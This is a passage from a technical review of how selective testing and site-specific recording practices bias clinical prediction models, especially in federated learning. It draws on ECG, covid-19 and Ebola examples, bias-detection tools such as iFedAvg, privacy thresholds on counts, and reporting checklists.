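Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity, or recall, appears to be 91%. It cleared 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It applies the cancer rate among people who had a biopsy to everyone with the same scan result, which gives the last column of the table. If $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people with abnormal and normal scans, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of biopsied people in each group who have cancer, then

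$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{n_+\,p_+}{n_+\,p_+ + n_-\,p_-}$$

The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, so the scan misses many more cancers than it first appeared to. Corrections on real data can also be substantial. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, correction lowered the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%. Each site in a federation could make this correction with its own counts, without sharing records.

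The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also sent people with a normal scan for biopsy because of a lump the doctors had felt, cancer would be more common among the 40 biopsied people than among the other 360, and the correction would overestimate how many cancers the scan misses. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that in such cases the scan's predictive values (the chance of disease given each result) are also wrong.

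Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be very imprecise, because a few biopsies are used to represent hundreds of people. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the confirming test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people who all had the confirming test would have been as precise.

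### Leaving out untested patients

A developer training a model must also decide what to do with untested patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how leaving them out can teach a model the reverse of the truth. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it with cardiac catheterisation, threading a tube into the heart's arteries. The models' only input is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

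Some forms of the syndrome leave the ECG normal. A doctor will catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is worrying, such as severe chest pain or an abnormal blood test. Suppose 5% of patients with normal ECGs have hidden disease, and doctors catheterise 60% of these but only 3% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease among the catheterised patients are

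$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.60}{0.03}\approx 1.05$$

which is a probability of 51%. Among patients with normal ECGs who were not catheterised, it is 2%. A model trained only on catheterised patients would conclude that a normal ECG is dangerous.

Schubert and colleagues found a pattern like this in the records of an American emergency department. They trained three models on 2,437 visits in which patients were catheterised, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770 in catheterised patients. In 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, the same models' scores predicted heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance. Nobody can know which untested patients needed a stent, so the two groups had different outcome measures, and selection may not account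 for the whole drop.

A second experiment kept the outcome and the untested patients the same but changed what the models were trained to predict. The training data came from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had been catheterised. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709 in the untested American patients. One trained to detect unstable angina, which often does not, had an AUROC of 0.310. The tenth of patients with the lowest angina scores had an event rate of 34.3%, compared with 5.7% for the tenth with the highest. These results fit the explanation well. The result for a type of heart attack that can also occur with a normal ECG fits it less well, because a model trained to detect it transferred successfully, with an AUROC of 0.680.

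In simulations, weighting patients by their chance of being tested prevented the reversal when the weights used everything that had influenced doctors' decisions to test, but not when they used only the model's inputs. Hospital records rarely contain everything that influences those decisions.

### Counting untested patients as healthy

The other option is to label every untested patient as negative. Developers often do this for conditions defined by a laboratory test, such as sepsis, because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. But some untested patients have the disease, and if testing rates differ between sites or groups of patients, so does the number of sick patients mislabeled as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call such differences in testing rates disparate censorship, whether they occur between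 groups such as men and women or between the patients of different hospitals.

The simulation had a low-risk and a high-risk group, with ten measurements for each patient. Patients had the disease if a score based on the measurements exceeded 5. Doctors found every case in the low-risk group, but in the high-risk group they reliably tested only patients whose scores exceeded a second threshold, which the researchers raised in steps from 5 to 7. High-risk patients below this threshold had a 5% chance of being tested.

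| Wrong labels in the high-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group | AUROC, low-risk group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.007 |
| 38% | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.014 |
| 68% | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.050 |

The model's accuracy fell further in the low-risk group than in the high-risk group, even though the low-risk group had perfect labels. This is probably because most sick people in the low-risk group had scores only a little above 5. In the high-risk group, patients with such scores were sick but labelled healthy, so the model learned to classify people with those scores as healthy in both groups. In a federation, incomplete testing at one site could similarly reduce the model's accuracy at a site that tests thoroughly.

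Different testing rates do not always cause such gaps. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap disappears with enough data if the two groups have the same mix of patients and the same relation between measurements and disease. It can also disappear if doctors are always more likely to test patients at higher risk, because the wrong labels do not change how patients rank by risk. The predicted probabilities would still be too low, and AUROC does not measure this error.

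Differences in testing often shrink when similar patients are compared. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two American hospitals. At the Boston hospital, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely to have a complete blood count. After the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the difference was 1.7 points. For blood cultures, which doctors use to diagnose serious infections, it was 0.9 points. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Urgency scores may reflect bias, but the results were similar without them.

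In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) propose an alternative to both options:

1. Train a model on the tested patients.
2. Use its predicted probabilities as provisional labels for the untested.
3. Retrain on the real and provisional labels together, with a penalty that lowers the prediction for an untested patient. The penalty is stronger for the kinds of patient whom doctors usually test.
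4. Repeat the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of patients. Counting the rest as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for training on tested patients alone. The new method was more dependable, with a worst result of 0.768 compared with 0.623. On records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, with simulated decisions about whom to test for sepsis, the new method's median was 0.620, close to the 0.633 a model achieved with the true labels.

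These simulations assume that the model's inputs include everything that links testing to disease. Schubert and colleagues instead studied a situation in which doctors act on information that the model lacks. This difference probably explains why leaving out untested patients worked well in one paper and badly in the other. The new method also cannot learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

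Testing everyone for research avoids the problem, but better labels do not necessarily mean better predictions for each group. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diabetes diagnoses with models trained on measured HbA1c. Each model chose 10% of the participants for testing. Among non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, the diagnosis-trained model found 32% and the HbA1c-trained model found 89%. But the HbA1c-trained model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, compared with 26% for the diagnosis-trained model. About 3% of those selected by each model had diabetes, so the gain came from testing many more people in this group, with no improvement in choosing among them.

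### Covid-19: tests for the severely ill and for health workers

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, countries rationed scarce tests. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of the British rules before late April 2020, when tests went to front-line health workers and to people ill enough to need hospital care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of infected health workers and 10% of other infected people become severely ill. A database of positive tests would contain all the infected health workers, 20% of them severely ill, but only those other infected people who were severely ill. Health work would appear to protect against severe covid-19, although in this example it doubles the risk.

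Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here the collider is having a test, which depends on both occupation and severity. Restricting an analysis to people with one value of the collider can create an association between its causes, or reverse a real one.

Griffith and colleagues checked how selective testing was in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million British volunteers. Only 1,410 of 486,967 participants had covid-19 test data at the time. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 (32%) were associated with being tested, including medications, air pollution, frailty and ancestry. Any of these could show a false association with covid-19 among tested people. The analysis does not show how many did, because no one knew which untested participants were infected.

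Users of a symptom-tracking app who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as other users to report symptoms that suggested covid-19. Among users who had been tested, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. The app's researchers calculated that selective participation could explain the original association.

Collider bias does not always harm prediction. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model trained on tested people in London could predict test results well in the north-east of England if both places chose people for testing in the same way. It would do worse at predicting infection in the general population. In a federation whose sites follow different testing rules, a model that predicts test results well at one site may not do so at another.

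Weighting could in principle help correct for who gets tested, but UK Biobank lacked data on some of the main reasons for testing, such as symptoms. Weighting also requires every kind of participant to have some chance of being tested (positivity), which is doubtful when tests are rationed.

### Ebola: admission, unclassified cases and broad screening

Among tested patients in the Ebola records, the odds of EVD were about 90 times higher at Kerry Town (96% positive) than at Makeni (21%). This may be partly because the epidemic had spread further in some districts than in others, but admission rules matter too. Some centres admitted only patients with a confirmed infection, while others admitted anyone who met the definition of a suspected case.

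A separate intercept for each centre could account for the difference if admission depended only on the diagnosis, but the definition of a suspected case relies on symptoms. A centre that admits people without EVD only if they have fever and vomiting will have few uninfected patients without those symptoms, so the symptoms will appear less useful for diagnosis than they are. The few EVD-negative patients at a centre like Kerry Town are also unlikely to be typical of people without the disease.

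*Epidemiological Data Management during an Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease* (Owada, Eckmanns and colleagues, 2016) reports that Sierra Leone still had a large number of suspected cases that had never been classified when its outbreak ended. Case forms arrived late or incomplete, and staff sometimes entered a patient's laboratory result as a new record instead of adding it to the existing one. The database could not show how many suspected cases were later confirmed. A "suspected" label could therefore mean that no one took a sample, or that a result existed elsewhere. Counting these people as negative would mislabel some who had Ebola, and leaving them out would give more weight to districts with better paperwork.

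A pilot in Forécariah, Guinea, shows how difficult it is to test everyone even when that is the policy. *Implementation of broad screening with Ebola rapid diagnostic tests in Forécariah, Guinea* (Jean Louis, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes 15 clinics that were supposed to give rapid tests for both Ebola and malaria to every patient with a fever or a recent history of one. In the six weeks before the pilot, 28 patients in the whole prefecture had an Ebola test. During the pilot, in October and November 2015, 1,628 of 2,787 eligible patients (58%) had one, and 2,633 (94%) had a malaria test. At Foya, by contrast, staff skipped the malaria test for some patients.

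Some eligible patients did not get an Ebola test because the clinic ran out of tests, the patient declined, or staff forgot or decided that a malaria test was enough. Other staff wrongly believed that the Ebola test was only for patients with a measured temperature of at least 38°C. Only 393 of the eligible patients had a measured temperature above 38°C, so a clinic that followed this rule would have left most eligible patients untested. The number of Ebola tests per malaria test ranged from 0.19 to 1.08 across clinics.

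All the Ebola tests on eligible patients were negative, so the pilot cannot show whether the untested patients were more or less likely to have Ebola. It does show that sites with the same written protocol can select patients quite differently.

### A worked example with two sites

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sites A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them infected. At both sites, half of the infected patients and a fifth of the others have a cough. Site A tests everyone. Site B tests only the severely ill, who include half of its infected patients with a cough and half of those without. They also include half of the uninfected patients with a cough, many of whom have another chest disease, but only 20 of the 640 patients with neither infection nor cough.

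| Tested patients | Infected | Not infected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, cough | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Site A, no cough | 100 | 640 | 14% |
| Site B, cough | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Site B, no cough | 50 | 20 | 71% |

At site A, a cough multiplies the odds of infection by 4. Among site B's tested patients, it divides them by 4, although the disease is the same. If $t_{yc}$ is the chance of a test for patients with infection status $y$ and cough status $c$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the odds ratio among tested patients is

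$$\text{OR}_{\text{tested}}=\text{OR}_{\text{true}}\times\frac{t_{11}\,t_{00}}{t_{10}\,t_{01}}=4\times\frac{0.5\times 0.03125}{0.5\times 0.5}=\frac{1}{4}$$

The fraction equals 1, and the bias disappears, if testing depends only on infection or only on cough. Here it depends on both.

Each site now fits a logistic regression, and the server averages the coefficients with equal weights. The coefficients for cough, 1.39 and −1.39, cancel out, so cough has no effect on the shared model's predictions. The averaged intercept gives every patient a predicted risk of 38%. At a third site, C, with the same kinds of patient, the model would predict 385 infections among 1,000 patients instead of 200.

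| Model sent to site C | Risk with a cough | Risk without a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 38% | 14% |
| Site B leaves out the untested, equal weights | 38% | 38% |
| Site B leaves out the untested, all tested patients weighted equally | 38% | 19% |
| Site B counts the untested as healthy, equal weights | 28% | 10% |

The third row shows the model that FedAvg is meant to produce when it weights sites by size. This model is less wrong because site B has only 200 tested patients. Counting the untested as healthy makes every risk too low, but it preserves most of the association with cough because site B finds half of its infections whether or not the patient has a cough. If site B tested infected patients mainly when they had no cough, counting the untested as healthy could also reverse the association.

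Ordinary hold-out tests would mislead the developer. Each site's own model has an AUROC of 0.65 on that site's tested patients, and site B's model predicts a lower risk for patients with a cough. The equally weighted shared model scores 0.50 at both sites. The developer would probably conclude that the sites need personalised models, but site B's model would have an AUROC of only 0.35 if staff used it on all of the site's patients. FedMoDN can handle sites that omit a diagnosis, which would not help here because site B does make this diagnosis, though only for selected patients.

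Griffith and colleagues think the best remedy for collider bias is better sampling at the design stage. Site B could test a random 100 of its 800 untested patients and count each one eight times in training. On average, this would restore the correct odds ratio of 4, but only about 12 of those 100 patients would be infected, so the estimate from site B alone would be imprecise.

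## Tests of tools for finding the bias, and reviews of whether studies look for it

Testing a random sample of patients takes staff time, so a federation first needs to know which sites and variables to suspect. Roschewitz and colleagues designed iFedAvg, the personalised method in the Ebola study, to identify suspect sites and variables from the model's parameters, without anyone opening another site's records.

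### How iFedAvg compares sites

iFedAvg's private input layer turns each input $x$ into $(x+b)\,w$, with a separate shift ($b$) and scale ($w$) for every variable at every site. Training starts with all shifts at 0 and scales at 1, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It then proceeds as in FedAvg, except that each site keeps its own shifts and scales.

The layer never mixes variables, so a site's shift for age applies only to age. Suppose one hospital treats children, another treats the elderly, and each has rescaled age to a mean of 0. Patients of average age at either hospital then enter the model with an age of 0. If age matters for the prediction, training can restore the difference through the hospitals' private shifts. The direction of those shifts then indicates which hospital has the older patients.

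After training, the sites share their private values, and the software draws one heatmap of the shifts and one of the scales, each covering every site and variable. It marks any site's value that is more than two standard deviations from the mean for that variable. It also marks a whole variable if the spread of its values across sites is unusual compared with other variables.

In the heatmap of scales for EVD diagnosis, Foya stood out for both diarrhoea and malaria. The researchers then plotted Foya's entries by diagnosis and found the recording practices. In a real federation, Foya's own staff would have to make that plot. Kailahun also stood out in the heatmap of shifts, because its patients took slightly longer to reach the centre. The heatmaps therefore don't show whether a clinic stands out because of a recording practice or an ordinary difference between patients.

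In another test, the researchers swapped the positive and negative EVD labels at Kailahun. They detected the swap with an optional second private layer, which shifts and scales the model's output. Kailahun's output scale became strongly negative, which reverses the prediction. This was an easy case because every label at the site was wrong. With the original labels, Foya's output scale for the positive class stood out, but the researchers could not link such deviations to anything obvious, such as the share of patients with EVD.

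The method works best if every site agrees to reveal its private values. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this reasonable, but they acknowledge that others could use the values to discriminate against a site, and they suggest hiding the sites' names. They prefer sharing these values to exchanging summary statistics, which may reveal more about patients and would require someone to check every variable at every site, including those that don't affect the model.

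### When the two-standard-deviation rule fails

The rule works poorly if several sites share a habit. Suppose $m$ of $n$ sites have the same unusual value and all the others have the same ordinary one. Each unusual site then lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. With 12 sites, as in the Ebola diagnosis data, a single unusual site lies 3.3 standard deviations away and two lie 2.2 away, so the rule marks them. Three lie only 1.7 away, and the rule marks none of them. In a federation of five or fewer sites, even a single unusual site cannot exceed two standard deviations, however extreme its value.

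The rule also produces false alarms. With 12 sites and 30 variables, there are 720 shifts and scales. If these varied only by chance and followed a bell curve, the rule would still mark roughly 20 to 30 of them. Roschewitz and colleagues accept that the false-alarm rate may be considerable, because they want to flag possible problems for experts in the field to judge. They did not measure that rate or how many recording practices the heatmap missed. Measuring either would require a full list of the practices at every centre.

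### What the Ebola scores can show

The table gives the results for EVD diagnosis. APFL, another personalised method, blends a local model with a shared one. The F1 here is an average of the scores for the positive and negative classes, weighted by class size.

| Method | Mean F1 | F1 at the worst site | Mean AUROC | AUROC at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFedAvg | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.909 | 0.799 |
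| One model on pooled records | 0.861 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.740 |
| Local training only | 0.844 | 0.654 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| APFL | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.860 | 0.694 |
| FedAvg | 0.773 | 0.452 | 0.879 | 0.770 |

iFedAvg did best on every measure, but its lead over FedAvg is much smaller in AUROC than in F1. FedAvg even had a higher mean AUROC than local training. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on a cut-off, so much of the gain in F1 probably came from raising or lowering all of a site's predictions to suit its share of EVD patients.

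The private layer can do this even with a variable that nobody at the site records, such as malaria at Kailahun, by changing the constant that replaces the missing values. If the heatmap marked malaria there, the reason might be unrelated to malaria.

On the second task, predicting which EVD patients would die, iFedAvg did no better on average than FedAvg (mean F1 0.669 versus 0.670). All the patients in this task had EVD, so a habit of recording malaria only for EVD patients could not help a model. We would expect a large gain in diagnosis and none in prognosis, as seen here, if the private layers had exploited recording practices. But the sites also differed less in this task, with death rates between 38% and 67%, so there was less for personalisation to adjust.

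These scores cannot show that iFedAvg removed the bias at Foya, because staff recorded the held-out patients under the same rules as the training patients. The layer removes information only if a scale is exactly 0. With any other scale, a positive test, a negative test and a gap still produce three different numbers, which the shared network can distinguish. Roschewitz and colleagues describe the diarrhoea bias at Foya as identified and corrected, but also warn that overcompensating for local biases can do harm.

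### Comparing image features across sites

Naumova, Devos and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to chest X-rays in *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning*. Their network, MyTH, learns a set of prototypes, which are small image features typical of a diagnosis, and classifies an X-ray by how closely its parts match them. Each site trains one model alone and another with the federation, then marks the areas of its own X-rays that best match the local and shared prototypes. If the two sets of areas differ greatly, the data at some site may be biased.

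The researchers divided X-rays from one hospital at random among four simulated sites and introduced a bias at one of them. In the first test, they added a small red emoji to every X-ray of an enlarged heart. In the second, they replaced the site's X-rays of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with X-rays that showed chest drains. Doctors often insert a drain after diagnosing an effusion, so the drain reveals the diagnosis, much as a malaria entry did at Foya.

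The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score 50%. Without the bias, the shared model scored 74% on both diagnoses.

| Model | Emoji, biased site | Emoji, other sites | Drains, biased site | Drains, other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased site's local model | 100% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Biased site's personalised model | 90% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
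| Shared model | 62% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

The emoji model would have looked perfect in a hold-out test at the biased site. The X-rays with drains did not necessarily show any fluid, so wrong labels may explain part of the collapse in the second test.

In the emoji test, the biased site's local prototypes matched the emoji while the shared ones matched the heart, so the biased site could see the problem. But the shared prototypes looked medically sensible even though the shared model's accuracy at the unbiased sites had fallen to 56%. In the drain test, the shared prototypes moved to the upper chest, where drains are common. The unbiased sites could notice this more easily than the biased site, whose local prototypes had also moved there.

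Personalisation made the bias harder to find. The personalised models kept most of their layers private, and at the biased site their prototypes looked much like the local ones. The models also preserved the shortcut, as the scores of 90% and 50% show. That result adds to the concern that iFedAvg's private layer could preserve a leak at Foya, although the two designs differ.

Naumova and colleagues relied on visual inspection and did not report whether clinicians not told about the bias could identify the site. The four sites were random parts of one hospital's data, so they lacked the ordinary differences in equipment and patients that would cause false alarms. The researchers call for tests with more sites and a prospective study in a clinic.

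### Tools from 2025 and 2026

*FedNAMs* (2025) describes a model that gives each variable its own small network and adds up the outputs, so a site can plot each variable's effect. In one example, predicted risk rose sharply with resting blood pressure at one site and hardly changed at another. A plot for malaria at Foya would probably show high predicted risk for both positive and negative test results and a dip at 0.5, the value entered when a result is missing, which would give staff a good reason to check the records.

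Developers do not always treat such differences as warnings. *FedEHR-Agents* (2026) compares three hospitals' models for predicting death and finds that the same variables, such as kidney function and markers of inflammation, affect the predictions differently. It attributes this to a combination of patient populations, disease prevalence and local clinical practice, and presents it as evidence that the method preserves useful local patterns. A recording practice like Foya's could also produce such a difference.

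A tool that makes sites' explanations agree could hide evidence of the bias. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), each site trains a simple model to imitate the main one and uses it to summarise which groups of inputs matter for each diagnosis. The server combines these summaries into a consensus, and a penalty pulls each site's explanation towards it without altering the main model. At Foya, this could make the explanation resemble those of other centres while the main model still relied on malaria entries. The same software could serve as a warning system if each site measured its distance from the consensus without the penalty.

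Other tools, such as *CADRE* (Hiniduma, Li and colleagues, 2025), check the data before training. The members of a federation agree on rules, remedies and measures of data quality, and each site runs the checks locally and shares a report. The experiments covered seven problems, including duplicate records, outliers and class imbalance, but not missing values. But users can add their own measures, so a federation could write a rule that flags any variable whose recording rate depends on the outcome.

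*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to work out which sites can take part in a study and to write the code that prepares their data. The system was tested on 39 simulated sites with retinal images and four tasks. Based on summaries alone, the server kept every suitable combination of site and task but also 17 unsuitable ones. Checks at the sites then removed all 17 without losing a suitable one. These checks establish whether a site has the data a task needs, but finding Foya's practice would require a further check of which patients have an entry.

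### Checks that need only counts

A federation can look for the bias without any of these tools. For each variable, a site counts how many patients with and without the outcome have a recorded value. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the recording rates in the two groups, a model that knows only whether the field is filled can reach an AUROC of

$$\frac{1+|r_1-r_0|}{2}$$

This is 0.90 for malaria at Foya, assuming as before that 80% of its EVD patients had an entry. It is 0.53 at GOAL's centre in Port Loko, where staff tested nearly everyone, and 0.50 at Kailahun, which recorded no malaria results. Each site needs its own count because the proof by Vazquez and colleagues requires that recording not depend on the outcome at any site, and combined counts could hide a site where it does.

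A difference in recording rates is worth investigating but does not prove that anything is wrong. If doctors test older patients more often and older patients have more disease, patients with the disease will tend to have more tests recorded. Small sites will also show differences by chance. If a site has 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without, and records each of 30 variables for a random half of patients, one or two variables will typically differ by more than 20 percentage points between the groups. Equal rates don't guarantee good data, since staff might record mainly positive results in both groups.

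Counting missing values one variable at a time can also miss patterns across several variables. To find these, each site can train a model to predict the outcome using only which values are missing, then test it on held-out patients and report the numbers of right and wrong predictions. High accuracy shows that the gaps are informative, but not whether they leak the diagnosis. For example, the Munich model based only on the number and time span of blood tests used information available before the prediction. To identify leaks, staff still have to say which fields they fill in after the diagnosis.

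Another check is to leave one site out of training, test the model there, and repeat this for every site. The left-out site needs to return only counts of right and wrong predictions. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a network studying anal cancer used this check and found consistent performance. Like any external test, it can reveal a recording habit only if the left-out site does not share that habit, and the score may drop for other reasons.

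Personalised models are harder to test on a left-out site because that site has no private parameters. With iFedAvg, the site could set its shifts to 0 and its scales to 1, but this would test only the shared network. If the site instead trained its shifts and scales on its own finished records, it could bring its own recording practice into the model.

The fourth check tests the model using only the information staff would have when they need the prediction. Developers list every field that staff would not yet have filled in, blank those fields for all test patients, and run the model again. They should also compare the average predicted risk with the actual rate of disease, because AUROC may not reveal that predicted risks are uniformly too low, as in the earlier Foya example.

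Blanking would detect Foya's malaria problem but miss its diarrhoea problem. Staff can ask about diarrhoea at triage, so the field would stay in the model. They would then fill it in for nearly everyone, whereas in the training data it was systematically missing for patients without EVD. Comparing recording rates by diagnosis would reveal this pattern. Measuring how much it harms predictions would require some patients without EVD whose diarrhoea entries are complete.

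Overall completeness is a poor substitute for any of these checks. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, a study of five intensive-care databases, applied a 30% completeness threshold, which excluded 87% of episodes from HiRID, a Swiss database with automated readings every two to five minutes, but only 10% from MIMIC-IV. Like the N3C study's exclusion rules, such a threshold cannot show whether gaps in the data depend on the outcome.

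Sites that impute missing values need to check the results too. Rehák Bučková and colleagues recommend several measures, including how often the true value lies within the range of imputed values and how well imputation preserves correlations between variables. Even when values were missing at random, the best methods' 95% ranges contained only about 80% of true values. A site can run this test by hiding some of its recorded values and imputing them. Foya has no malaria results from EVD-negative patients to hide, so it could not test imputation of the values that matter most.

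### Protecting patients when counts are small

Counts can identify people. If a small clinic reports one EVD-negative patient with malaria, someone who knows that patient may learn the result. Two larger counts that differ by only one patient can also reveal that patient's result. Federations therefore suppress or round small counts, which can hide the bias.

*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running federated studies. By default, FL-Net returns zero for any count below 100 and rounds larger counts up to two significant figures, so 123 becomes 130. Sites can change the threshold and limit how often someone may repeat a query. The table applies the default to Foya, again assuming 360 malaria entries, and to an invented site that has the same patients and tests 80% of them.

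| Patients | Foya | Site that tests 80% of everyone | Reported for either site |
|---|---|---|---|
| With EVD | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| With EVD and a malaria entry | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Without EVD | 114 | 114 | 120 |
| Without EVD, with a malaria entry | 0 | 91 | 0 |

The two sites' reported counts are identical, although one site has the most extreme recording practice possible and the other has none. With a threshold of 11, which some privacy rules use, the last row would show 0 for Foya and 91 for the other site. At Nzérékoré, which had about 79 patients with EVD and 58 without, the default threshold would reduce every count by diagnosis to zero.

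A site could instead compare the rates itself and report only whether they differ by more than an agreed amount, such as 20 percentage points. One yes-or-no answer reveals much less about any patient than a table of counts, but sites would still need to limit repeated questions that change the groups or thresholds slightly.

### What reviews of federated studies found

Few studies report basic checks. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023) reviewed 89 papers that proposed new federated methods for health data. Most did not report whether their data had missing values. Only two described imputing them, and both also deleted variables with many gaps. Almost none examined whether variables were comparable across sites. Two tested their models on both internal and external held-out patients, and ten released their code.

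Only 21 of the papers behind the figures on missing values used electronic health records or other tabular clinical data. Many of the others used images, where an empty field matters less. But reviews limited to tabular records have also found poor reporting. *Federated and distributed learning applications for electronic health records* (2023), which covered 34 papers on structured data, found that many gave too little information about how researchers had prepared the data.

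Studies that test missing data may use the easiest kind. *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction*, which used survey data from Ghana, removed 5 to 20% of values completely at random at five simulated sites. It calls this a conservative assumption that gives a lower bound on robustness to other kinds of gaps. The result is more likely an upper bound, because random gaps contain no information about the outcome for a model to learn. In the MIMIC experiment by Swamy and colleagues, only gaps tied to the diagnosis made the comparison model collapse.

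Most federated health studies also involve no real-world use. A systematic review by Ting and colleagues (2024) found a real-life application in 5.2% of 612 studies. In *Federated learning in healthcare*, Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026) counted 25 real deployments among 772 studies (3.2%). They conclude that the main obstacles are infrastructure and organisation, not algorithms. Because deployments are rare, researchers have had few chances to see how a federated model behaves when staff use it or when recording practices change.

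One recent deployment shows how much the reason for a test can matter. In *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026) trained a model at an Amsterdam hospital and the English blood donation service to predict iron deficiency, defined as a ferritin level below 15 micrograms per litre. Doctors in Amsterdam ordered ferritin tests for particular patients, while the donor study tested everyone. Iron deficiency appeared in 2.8% of the hospital's training samples and 19.5% of the donors'.

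FedAvg had a lower AUROC than local training at both sites. A personalised method raised AUROC from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 among donors. These figures cannot measure how well the model works for hospital patients whom doctors chose not to test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AUROC differed between the sites because their testing policies led to differences in case severity. They argue that studies should report the clinical origin of the label as well as how common it is.

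### Reporting rules and recording forms

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, lists what authors should report about a clinical prediction model. The items include how and when staff measured each input, how the authors handled missing data, how much was missing in each data source or setting, and what users should do when an input is unavailable or of poor quality. Honestly reporting when Foya's staff recorded malaria would expose the leak. But the checklist does not specifically include the number of missing values for each outcome, which is the most useful count, so a paper could follow the checklist and still omit it.

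Good reporting does not ensure a sound study. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* found that most of 13 federated studies met the main requirements of the original TRIPOD reporting guideline, but rated six of the 13 at high risk of bias. The 2023 review of 89 papers calls for checklists designed for federated health studies. Such a checklist could require each site to report its recording rates by outcome and explain large differences.

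Better forms would make those explanations easier to obtain. A blank malaria box can mean that the test was negative, that no one did it, or that no one entered the result. A form with only a "yes" box is ambiguous in the same way, which may be why the Ebola platform has records of pregnancies but lists no woman with confirmed EVD as not pregnant. A clearer malaria question would offer "positive", "negative", "result awaited" and "not tested", so that a blank would mean only "not recorded". It would also have space for the time of the test and the reason for not testing, such as no kits, refusal or a diagnosis already made.

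The database must keep the different reasons for missing data separate. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has codes for absent data such as "not asked", "asked but declined" and "not performed". If a developer later replaces all of them with 0.5, the distinction is lost. Giving the model every code is also risky, because "not tested, Ebola ruled out" reveals the diagnosis. Some reasons should therefore be kept for auditing the data and left out of the model's inputs.

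Extra questions also take time, and staff in protective suits had little of it. If a form can't be saved until every box is filled, hurried staff may enter "negative" for tests they never did. Making "not recorded" the default would remove the pressure to invent an answer.
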